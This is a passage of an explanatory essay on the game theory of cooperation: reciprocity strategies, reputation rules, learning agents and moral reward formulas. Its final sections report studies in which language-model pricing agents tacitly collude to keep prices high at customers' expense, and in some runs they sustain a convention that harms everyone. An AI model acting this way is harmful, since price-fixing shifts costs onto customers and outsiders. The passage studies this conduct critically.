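| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 6% |

If players meet at random, tit-for-tat players earn a higher average payoff than defectors only when their share of the population exceeds c(1 − w) / [w(b − c)]. They lose c whenever they meet a defector and can recover the loss only by meeting one another, so a single tit-for-tat player among defectors always does worse than they do. Reciprocity can therefore last when w ≥ c/b, but this condition does not explain how it starts.

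A population of tit-for-tat players can also become vulnerable to defectors. Unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players when nobody defects, so their numbers can grow by chance. If they become common enough, defectors can thrive by exploiting them.

### What one mistake does

The calculation above assumes that players always make the move they intend. Suppose instead that two players are cooperating and player 1 defects by accident in round 2. The table shows what happens next under three rules, with player 1's move listed first.

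| Round | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat, if player 1 forgives in round 4 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they start taking turns punishing each other. With b = 3 and c = 1, each then earns 3 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 1 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. Another mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, which only a further mistake can end. In a very long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. However rare their mistakes are, they therefore cooperate only half the time and earn the same on average as two players who choose by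 tossing coins.

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with some probability q. If q is one third, a mistake leads to two acts of retaliation on average before cooperation returns. More forgiveness would restore cooperation sooner but also weaken the deterrent against defection. A defection lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by only 1 − q, so the condition for withstanding defection becomes w(1 − q) ≥ c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and a game that almost always continues, a player can safely forgive nearly two thirds of defections.

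Win-stay, lose-shift, the rule from the minimal social situation, here means repeating a move if the partner cooperated and changing it if the partner defected. After the mistake, player 1 has done well, so it defects again, while player 2 has done badly, so it switches to defection. Both have now done badly, so both switch back to cooperation. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) classifies tit for tat as a reactive strategy, meaning one that responds only to the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift also uses the player's own last move, so it is a memory-one strategy.

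Nowak and Sigmund argued in 1993 that win-stay, lose-shift outperforms tit for tat. It also stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, because a player who accidentally defects against one earns a higher payoff and so keeps defecting. But the rule is weaker against unconditional defectors, because it cooperates with them every second round, giving them the benefit b each time. To withstand them, it requires w ≥ c/(b − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and w is the probability of another round. When b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is one half, compared with one third for tit for tat.

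Small errors also change the order of Axelrod's rankings. Knight and colleagues repeated his second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that each move would flip. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They acknowledge that this is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have made their programs more forgiving if they had known about the errors.

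*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different sizes, lengths and error rates, and found none that did well across all these conditions. Generosity helped when there were errors, while readiness to retaliate helped in short matches. The best strategies tended to cooperate about as often as the rest of the field. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious or too clever, but the successful strategies were often clever and slightly envious.

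### Extortion

Tit for tat limits how much a partner can gain by defecting, but never puts its user ahead. In 2012 Press and Dyson described strategies that can, called zero-determinant strategies after a step in the mathematical proof. A zero-determinant strategy forces a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does. An extortionate version makes the user's gain over mutual defection a multiple of the partner's gain.

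For b = 3 and c = 1, the following memory-one strategy earns its user exactly twice the partner's payoff. The third column shows the user's payoff minus twice the partner's, and the fourth shows the user's new probability of cooperating minus the user's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection).

| Last round | Probability of cooperating next | User's payoff − 2 × partner's payoff | Change in cooperation |
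|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | 2 − 4 = −2 | −0.2 |
| Only the user cooperated | 0.3 | −1 − 6 = −7 | −0.7 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | +0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is one tenth of the payoff difference. Over a very long game, the changes must average zero because the user's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The payoff differences must therefore also average zero, which means the user earns twice what the partner earns.

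Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in five rounds out of seven and earns about 2.29 per round, while the partner earns 1.14. The partner could resist by cooperating less, but that would also lower their own payoff, so a partner interested only in their own score does best by always cooperating.

Extortioners do badly against one another. If each of two players must earn twice as much as the other, both must earn zero. In the example, once both have defected, neither ever cooperates again. Tit for tat keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, so an extortioner who meets a tit-for-tat player also earns zero.

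This matters most in a large population, where each player's success depends on many different partners. Tit-for-tat players who mostly meet one another earn 2 per round. An extortioner who joins them earns nothing, so it will not spread. Among unconditional cooperators, the extortioner does spread at first, earning 2.29 against their 2. But in a large population of these two types, the advantage disappears once extortioners make up a fifth of it, because they meet one another too often. In a population of two, outscoring one partner is enough to succeed. Adami and Hintze's 2013 paper, whose title ends "winning is not everything", made this evolutionary objection.

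The tournaments also provide little evidence that extortion works well. Glynatsi and colleagues report that zero-determinant strategies generally do poorly in them. Knight and colleagues added such strategies to Axelrod's second field, along with others from a later tournament, and found the zero-determinant strategies scattered through the ranking. The overall winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy rather than an extortionate one.

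### Helping strangers with a good name

All these rules depend on meeting the same partner again. Indirect reciprocity removes that requirement, but players then need a way to judge strangers. In 1998 Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring, in which helping someone raises a player's reputation score and refusing to help lowers it. Players help those with high scores and refuse those with low ones.

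The objection is that refusing to help a bad partner also damages your own score. Suppose Anna refuses to help someone without cause and her score becomes bad. Ben then refuses to help Anna, as the rule requires, and his score becomes bad too. Carla, who knows only Ben's score, refuses to help him, and so on. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ben would lose 1 by helping Anna but protect help worth 3 later, so he does better to help her if the chance that he will need his good score is more than one third. Because people want to keep a good reputation, they are unwilling to punish those with a bad one, so defectors benefit.

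Standing rules answer this by taking account of why a player refused to help. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, define four rules for assigning reputations:

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
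| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Under simple standing or stern judging, Ben can refuse to help Anna, who has a bad reputation, and keep his own good one, so others have no reason to refuse him in turn. Someone who helps Anna keeps a good reputation under simple standing but gets a bad one under stern judging. Simple standing therefore allows unconditional cooperators to remain in good standing and perhaps spread. Shunning has the same weakness as image scoring, because it also gives Ben a bad reputation for refusing Anna.

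This solution depends on people agreeing about who is bad. If an observer has not heard what Anna did, Ben's justified refusal looks like an unprovoked one. Image scoring doesn't have this problem, since an observer only needs to see what Ben did.

### Can learning agents discover the value of a reputation?

The theory above compares fixed rules. A learning agent must instead discover that it is worth helping others to build a good reputation. This is hard because helping lowers the agent's reward immediately, and any benefit comes later from someone else.

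Smit and Santos tested this in a donation game with b = 10 and c = 1, using 50 agents split into a majority group of 45 and a minority group of five. Each agent kept running estimates of the value of helping and of refusing, which depended on the recipient's reputation and whether the recipient belonged to its own group. When an agent received help, it credited the benefit to its own most recent action in the same kind of situation. Actions, judgements and readings of reputations each had a 1 per cent error rate. Each simulation ran for 250,000 interactions and was repeated with 50 random seeds.

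Stern judging produced high cooperation and similar average payoffs for both groups. These results were less reliable when stern judging applied within groups and image scoring between them. Some populations still learned to cooperate fairly, but in many only the majority benefited. A high overall rate of cooperation could hide this inequality because the majority made up 90 per cent of the population.

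*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results from a larger population. Five hundred learning agents played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against random partners and could see both players' reputations. They learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but ended in mutual defection under image scoring and shunning, which matches the argument about justified refusal. Once enough agents were helping only those with good reputations, the rest quickly followed, and this tipping point was lower under stern judging.

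Earlier studies had reached more pessimistic conclusions about reputation among learning agents. Chiva Gil attributes the difference largely to the learning algorithm and to what the agents can observe. With the same game and the same stern judging rule, some algorithms reached the tipping point before defectors took over and others did not. A reputation rule that works for players with fixed strategies may therefore fail for agents that have to learn. In both studies, a central rule gave each agent a single public reputation, so agents never had lasting private disagreements about who was good.

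### Artificial players in a public goods game

A recent model from Christoph Adami's group asks whether artificial players can make the other players more cooperative. The preprint is Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, and the results appeared in *npj Complexity* in 2026, according to a Michigan State University notice, Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*

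In Hintze and Adami's model, 1,024 evolving players each have their own probability of contributing in a public goods game with four neighbours. A player who contributes gives up one unit, and the pooled contributions are multiplied by m. Players who earn more leave more descendants, and mutations occasionally change a player's probability of contributing. The researchers replaced varying shares of the four neighbours with artificial players and ran each condition 100 times for 10,000 generations.

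In one version, the artificial players always had to contribute. This raised the total number of contributions but did not make the evolving players more cooperative. Each unit a player contributes still returns only m/5 to that player, however generous the neighbours are, so the player recovers the contribution only when m is at least 5.

Another version let each evolving player control its artificial neighbours through a second probability, which also evolved. The evolving players did not bear their artificial neighbours' costs, so they came to exploit them, keeping their own units while making the neighbours contribute. The threshold stayed at 5.

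Cooperation rose only when the artificial players imitated the evolving player, by contributing with the same probability. If a share a of the four neighbours does this, a player who decides to contribute brings in 4a further contributions on average. One's own unit then returns m(1 + 4a)/5, so contributing pays when

m ≥ 5 / (1 + 4a).

The threshold falls from 5 with no imitators to 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours imitate and to about 1.67 when half do. The simulations closely matched this prediction. Imitation works here, as tit for tat does, because a player's cooperation leads others to cooperate. These imitators respond within the same round, whereas tit for tat responds in the next one.

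No people took part in the model, although Kish's subtitle refers to AI agents overriding "natural human greed". The artificial players need no intelligence, since each only follows a rule, and they copy without error. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that real agents would make mistakes and that people do not simply maximise their payoffs. Only the central player's payoff affects evolution, so the model does not cover who would fund the artificial players' contributions.

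### Conditions that are enough

Each of these models gives sufficient conditions for cooperation under its own assumptions. In the stern judging row, v is the chance that a player will later need help from someone who checks reputations.

| What sustains cooperation | Sufficient condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | w ≥ c/b | w ≥ 1/3 | no mistakes |
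| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one third of defections | w ≥ 1.5c/b | w ≥ 1/2 | mistakes are rare |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | w ≥ c/(b − c) | w ≥ 1/2 | mistakes are rare |
| Stern judging | v ≥ c/b | v ≥ 1/3 | everyone agrees on reputations |
| Imitating neighbours, groups of five | m ≥ 5/(1 + 4a) | does not apply | perfect, immediate copying |

Under the first four conditions, reciprocators can withstand a few defectors once reciprocity is common. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in all four cases, because helping brings no benefit if nobody reciprocates. With imitating neighbours, however, contributing gives a higher payoff than defecting once the threshold is passed, whatever the other evolving players do. None of these conditions is necessary for cooperation, and Hintze and Adami list several other proposed routes to it, including costly punishment and competition between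 groups. Finding cooperation in a real population therefore does not show that reciprocity caused it.

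## How can a moral theory be written into a game?

A researcher writes a moral standard into a game by giving a player something to maximise other than its own payoff. The payoff table stays the same, but after each round a formula turns the players' moves or earnings into an intrinsic reward. Tit for tat can survive among selfish players because reciprocity increases a player's own payoff, but an agent with an intrinsic reward may cooperate even without that benefit.

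The examples below use the first section's prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the partner's by two.

### Five moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues based their 2023 formulas on three traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total welfare it produces, deontological ethics by whether it breaks a moral rule, and virtue ethics by whether it expresses a good trait such as fairness or kindness. In the table, x is the agent's payoff in the current round and y is the partner's. The last four columns give the agent's reward for each outcome.

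| Agent | Reward | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | x | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | x + y | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between x and y) / (x + y) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
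| Mixed | half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian always cooperates, because cooperating raises the total payoff from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 4 to 5 if the partner defects. The kind agent also always cooperates, but its choice does not depend on the payoffs.

The equality agent does best by making the same move as its partner. It gets the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, although both players' payoffs are lower. Its reward also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If every payoff rose by two points, the reward for an unequal outcome would rise from 0.4 to 0.67, while the utilitarian's choices would stay the same.

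The deontological agent must cooperate after its partner cooperates, but it may do anything after its partner defects. Of the sixteen policies available to an agent that remembers one round, four never incur the penalty. They include both tit for tat and unconditional cooperation, so the rule permits retaliation but does not require it.

### What the agents learned

The agents store their estimates in a table, where Q(s, a) is the eventual reward they expect from action a after the pair of moves s. After every round they correct one entry:

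Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.01 × [reward + 0.9 × (best estimate in the new situation) − Q(s, a)].

The agents learn by tabular Q-learning. A learning rate of 0.01 keeps each correction small, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. The agents choose entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves falls steadily to zero. Tennant and colleagues paired each of the six types with every type, including itself, in the prisoner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt. They ran each pairing 100 times, with 10,000 rounds per run.

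In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents never defected, so they cooperated with one another and the selfish agent exploited them in every run. The reward alone doesn't explain why the deontological agent cooperates after an opponent defects, because both of its actions then score zero and neither leads to an unavoidable penalty later. Some other feature of the program must have determined its choice.

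The equality agent avoided exploitation by defecting against the selfish agent in every run. But two equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time, and the equality agent exploited the four cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. Exploiting a cooperator does not increase its reward, and longer training corrected this behaviour. Giving the mixed agent equal weights on equality and kindness did not protect it from exploitation. Under its reward formula, it should cooperate even with a defector unless equality has more than five eighths of the weight. In the experiments, only a very high weight on equality made it more defensive.

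The results from the other two games are harder to interpret. In the stag hunt, a selfish agent earns 5 points by cooperating with a cooperator and 4 by defecting, yet it exploited its partners in up to 43 per cent of runs. In the volunteer's dilemma, it earns more by defecting on a cooperator, yet it ended in mutual cooperation with the four cooperative types more than 40 per cent of the time. Selfishness explains neither result, but the random play at the start of training may. Against a random partner, both actions earn an average of 3 points in both games, so an agent might settle on either one and, as random moves become rarer, have little chance to discover its mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting earns one point more than cooperating from the start.

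Simulation was also hardly needed to predict what a utilitarian agent would do, because in all three games cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the partner does. A failure to cooperate could only have meant that the agent had not learned properly. The results for the equality agent are more informative, since its best action depends on what its partner is learning at the same time.

### When agents can choose their partners

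A second study, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), let agents choose whom to play with and added four antisocial types, which reverse the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness rewards. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, and the aggressive agent earns a reward whenever it defects. Each population had sixteen agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight.

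In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agents estimated the value of their choices with small neural networks instead of tables, using one network to choose partners and another to play. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

Cooperation reached about 70 per cent in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, but only about 60 per cent in those with a deontological majority, even though the deontological agents cooperated almost all the time. These agents had learned to choose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, who exploited them.

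Deontological agents seek out defectors because they are penalised only for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. Agents made a random move 5 per cent of the time, and half of those moves were defections. A deontological agent therefore defects by accident in 2.5 per cent of games against such a partner, for an average penalty of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points per game. Once an agent has learned the norm, avoiding this small penalty is its only reason to prefer one partner to another. The deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type but scored well by their own standard.

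Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, but they cooperated nearly 40 per cent of the time when equality agents were in the majority. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40 per cent. That rate can't be the whole explanation, because utilitarians cooperated more and selfish agents still learned to exploit them, eventually cooperating only 10 per cent of the time. A more likely reason is that equality agents try to match their partners. Since each agent sees only its partner's last move, an equality agent may end up copying that move, as tit for tat does, which makes defection less profitable. This population was also unusually unstable, so the average over 20 runs may hide large differences between runs.

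### Weighing fairness against self-interest

In these studies the moral reward replaces the game payoff completely, so the payoff never tempts the moral agents, and the size of the penalty or bonus hardly matters. Suppose instead that an agent receives its game payoff minus a penalty for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. If the agent considers only the current round and the penalty is more than one point, it will cooperate after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it will defect out of self-interest. Adding some selfishness to the deontological rule therefore produces tit for tat.

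Economists usually combine the two motives in a single formula. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed inequity aversion, in which people care about their own payoff but dislike earning either less or more than others. For two players the utility is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. When β is 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player.

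Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 1 − 3α |
| **Player defects** | 4 − 3β | 2 |

The player cooperates with a cooperator when 3 ≥ 4 − 3β, so β must be at least 1/3. This is lower than the 0.5 needed to give away a dollar, because cooperating gives up one point to close a gap of three. The player always defects against a defector, since 1 − 3α is always below 2. Unlike the equality agent, this player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, by 3 to 2.

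With β above 1/3, inequity aversion turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where the right choice depends on trust. If p is the probability that the partner will cooperate, the player should cooperate when

p ≥ (1 + 3α) / (3α + 3β).

With α and β both at 0.5, p must be at least 5/6, so a player who cares a good deal about fairness may still defect because of modest doubts about the partner. Fehr and Schmidt show the same problem in larger groups, where a single selfish player can sometimes lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good. Defection is therefore poor evidence that a player does not care about fairness.

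The formula also leaves out intentions, so a player with these preferences reacts to an unequal result in the same way whether the partner caused it on purpose or by accident. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter but exclude them because including them would make the model much harder to apply to markets and groups.

### What if everyone did the same?

Utilitarian and fairness-based players evaluate the actual outcome for both players. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, added a hypothetical outcome, the payoff a player would get if the partner acted in the same way. If π(s, t) is the payoff for playing s against t, the utility is

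(1 − κ) × π(s, t) + κ × π(s, s).

The number κ, from 0 to 1, measures the player's degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 chooses whatever would give the best result if both players did it. Alger and Weibull connect the κ = 1 case with Kant's principle that you should act only on a rule you could want everyone to follow.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is worth (1 − κ) × 4 + κ × 2 = 4 − 2κ, while cooperating is worth 3. Against a defector, defecting is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 1 + 2κ. Cooperating is worth at least as much in both cases when κ is at least 1/2, so homo moralis makes the same choice whatever the partner does. In any donation game, the condition for cooperating is κ ≥ c/b.

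Alger and Weibull also argue that evolution can favour this kind of preference, even when players cannot see one another's preferences. Suppose that a rare newcomer meets its own kind with probability σ and otherwise meets an established resident. Its average payoff from playing s among residents who play t is

(1 − σ) × π(s, t) + σ × π(s, s).

This is the utility of homo moralis with κ equal to σ. Residents with that degree of morality already choose the strategy that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best equal them. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) notes that evolution can therefore produce cooperation in social dilemmas without anyone consciously following the Golden Rule, provided players of the same type meet often enough. Whether morality evolves in the model depends on this assumption about who meets whom. If players meet at random, σ is zero and the model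 predicts selfishness, as *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out.

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the idea to larger groups. Each player imagines that every other player will, with probability κ, switch to that player's own strategy. In a public goods game with five players and multiplier m, contributing is then worthwhile when

m ≥ 5 / (1 + 4κ).

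Hintze and Adami found the same condition for players whose neighbours imitate them, except that theirs has the share of imitators where this one has κ. In their model the neighbours actually copy the player, whereas homo moralis only imagines being copied.

Play alone may not distinguish moral concern from a mistaken belief. According to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), the Kantian term works mathematically much like "magical thinking", the false belief that your own action affects what your partner does. A researcher could try to separate the two by asking players to predict their partner's move twice, first assuming that they themselves cooperate and then assuming that they defect. A magical thinker would give different predictions, while homo moralis would have no reason to change its prediction.

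### Telling the types apart

The kind agent and the utilitarian follow different principles, but both always cooperate in the 2023 study's three games. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a game in which helping someone reduces the total payoff.

Suppose each player starts a round with 4 points and can make a gift that takes 3 points from the giver and adds only 1 to the recipient. If both give, each has 2. If only one gives, the giver has 1 and the recipient 5. If neither gives, both keep 4. The table shows what each type of agent would choose in the current round if it knew its partner's move, which for the deontological agent means the partner's previous move.

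| Type | Dilemma, partner cooperates | Dilemma, partner defects | Gift, partner gives | Gift, partner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | defect | defect | keep | keep |
| Utilitarian | cooperate | cooperate | keep | keep |
| Kind or mixed | cooperate | cooperate | give | give |
| Deontological | cooperate | either | give | either |
| Equality | cooperate | defect | give | keep |
| Inequity-averse | cooperate if β ≥ 1/3 | defect | give if β ≥ 3/4 | keep |
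| Homo moralis | cooperate if κ ≥ 1/2 | cooperate if κ ≥ 1/2 | keep | keep |

The utilitarian agent does not give, because each gift lowers the combined score by two points, but the kind agent gives anyway. If two deontological agents start by giving, their rule forbids either of them to stop first, so they keep giving indefinitely and each earns 2 points per round instead of 4.

The test depends on what "kindness" means. The gift game is not a social dilemma, since keeping the points is best for both the individual and the pair. If the researcher labelled the choice that serves the group "cooperate", the kindness formula would reward keeping, and the kind agent would again act like the utilitarian. To test kindness as a willingness to help at a loss to oneself, the researcher has to reward giving.

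Even with both games, a utilitarian makes the same choices as a homo moralis with κ of 1/2 or more. A smaller benefit can distinguish them if κ is below 1. When cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 1.2, a utilitarian still cooperates, but a homo moralis does so only if κ is at least 5/6.

To distinguish a fully Kantian player (κ = 1) from a utilitarian, the researcher needs a job that requires only one volunteer. For example, both players receive 4 points if at least one volunteers and 1 if neither does, and volunteering costs 1 point. A utilitarian who knows that the partner has volunteered stays out, because a second volunteer would waste a point. A fully Kantian player volunteers, because both players get 3 points if both volunteer and only 1 if neither does. If players can randomise, the Kantian does best by volunteering with probability 5/6.

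### Are these still moral theories?

A philosopher could reasonably object that these formulas oversimplify the theories. Kant asks whether you could want everyone to act on your principle, and a penalty for defecting on someone who cooperated in the last round doesn't test this. Aristotle's virtues involve judgement about when and how to be generous, while the kind agent earns its bonus even for a gift that leaves the pair worse off. The utilitarian formula counts only the two players, so it ignores harm to anyone outside the game. Homo moralis comes closer to Kant because it universalises the player's strategy, but it then ranks strategies by their payoffs, whereas Kant didn't judge what is right by its results.

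Tennant and colleagues accept that their agents follow "very simplified forms of ethical systems". The best defence of these models is that each tests one implication of a theory. "Machines should never harm those who cooperate" is a definite rule, whether or not Kant would have accepted it. The 2024 study found that this rule can go wrong because agents can obey it by avoiding cooperators. Mistakes in such formulas could have practical consequences, because researchers have begun to fine-tune language models on them, as in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026).

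This defence works only if the conclusion is limited to what the formula represents. The deontological agents sought out defectors because they had a single duty, sometimes broke it by accident and lost nothing by being exploited. A fuller theory could add a duty not to encourage wrongdoing, or could excuse accidents, and either change might remove this behaviour. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to build an agent with only that one rule, but it is very weak evidence against deontological ethics.

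## Is cooperating in a game the same as behaving morally?

Tennant and colleagues reward their kind agent simply for cooperating. Some experiments go further and treat an agent's cooperation rate as a measure of how morally it behaves. Treating it this way needs an argument, because the label "cooperate" only describes payoffs. The best-known argument comes from the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation.

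### The case for equating them

Curry argues that human morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation that recur wherever people live together. He distinguishes seven kinds of moral behaviour: helping relatives, being loyal to a group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. Returning favours is the solution to the prisoner's dilemma, so even if Curry is right, an agent that cooperates in that game has shown only one of the seven.

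The theory explains why people hold certain moral beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are correct. To judge correctness, Hutchins (2024) proposes in *Morality as Cooperation Part II* to rank moral codes by how well the groups that adopt them do. A code is a set of limits on behaviour, such as a ban on theft, within which agents are free to pursue their own goals. Hutchins describes, but has not run, an experiment in which every member of a simulated group has the same code. Learning agents do as well for themselves as they can, including by exploiting loopholes, while an evolutionary search alters the codes and keeps those whose groups prosper.

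The proposal is attractive because the researcher would not have to decide in advance which rules are good. It also helps explain some very common rules, since bans on violence, theft and lying all make it easier to work together. Hutchins adds a test, adapted from Kant, of whether a type of action would help or hinder other agents if everyone were allowed to take it.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

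Two players can cooperate in a way that harms someone else. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a third party loses 5 points if both players cooperate and nothing if either player defects.

| Outcome | The two players | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3 | −5 | 1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 1 + 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 + 2 | 0 | 4 |

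The two players still face the same prisoner's dilemma, but the three people now have a total of 1 point if both players cooperate and 4 if both defect. Mutual cooperation earns the pair only 2 more points than mutual defection, so it does more harm than good whenever the outsider loses more than 2. The utilitarian agent from the previous section would still cooperate, because its formula counts only the two players. If it counted all three people, it would defect against a cooperator, for a total of 5 instead of 1, and cooperate with a defector, for a total of 5 instead of 4.

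Sellers who collude to keep prices high are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether language models collude in a simulated market with four sellers, whose products each cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price, is 1.33, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 2.05. If one seller drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08, so every seller has an incentive to defect. Lee instructed each model to maximise its long-run profit. The instructions did not mention coordination, and the sellers could not communicate. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

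In markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, the copies captured on average 79 per cent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Copies of GPT-5 Nano captured none of it because their average price of 2.62 was so high that many customers stopped buying, not because they were competing. All four models were their makers' cheapest, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

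Lee's formula puts consumer surplus, the benefit that customers get from buying, at 1.02 per round at the competitive price and 0.36 at the joint-profit price. Customers therefore lose 0.66 while the four sellers together gain 0.48, so the total falls, as it does in the invented example. Yet the Gemini and Claude sellers used words such as "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of the plans and notes they wrote for themselves.

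The conditions that protect cooperation can also protect collusion. Reciprocity requires players to care enough about later rounds and to know what their partners did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied both conditions in markets with language-model sellers. Two patient sellers set prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. With five patient sellers, it was 3 per cent. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sellers avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation, much as tit for tat discourages defection. Collusion may not always depend on retaliation, however. After the first 30 rounds, the Claude and Gemini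 sellers in Lee's markets answered a rival's new price cut with their own only about one time in five.

A defender of morality as cooperation can reply that price-fixing is a failure to cooperate with customers, and that a code permitting collusion does badly if the group includes customers as well as sellers. This reply gives the right answer in the invented example only because somebody decided to count the third party. Group success can't be used to decide whom to count, because the result depends on who is in the group. When the two players cooperate, they get 6 points instead of 4, but the group of three gets 1 instead of 4.

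Hutchins recognises part of this problem, criticising the repeated prisoner's dilemma for having no separate groups and calling the splitting of groups perhaps the most important way cooperation fails. Adding rival groups to the simulation would show the problem but not solve it, because a code that lets a group plunder its neighbours might score very well. Customers can at least shop elsewhere or campaign for competition law, but animals and future generations can neither reward a group nor retaliate against it, so a group that ignores them may lose nothing. The reason for taking them into account must therefore be something other than the benefits of cooperation.

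### Norms that are stable but worthless or cruel

A norm that does no good can last because people punish anyone who breaks it. Suppose the members of a community help one another in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, so each earns 2 points per round. They also require everyone to perform a ritual in which the performer loses 1 point and nobody benefits. Anyone who skips the ritual or refuses to help gets no more help, and neither does anyone who helps an outcast.

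Members who comply earn 1 point per round. A rule-breaker can earn at most 3 points in one round, by accepting help while neither helping nor performing the ritual, and earns nothing after that. If w is the probability of another round, complying is at least as good when 1/(1 − w) ≥ 3, or w ≥ 2/3. Without the ritual, the threshold would be 1/3. The ritual therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, but if members expect the community to last long enough, none of them gains by giving up the ritual alone, even though all of them would be better off without it.

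In four of the 20 Gemini markets in Lee's experiment, prices stayed at 3.00, where all the sellers had started. Each seller earned about 0.03 per round, less than half the competitive profit. According to Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54 in that round. Yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave. Customers were also much worse off than under competition, so the convention helped nobody.

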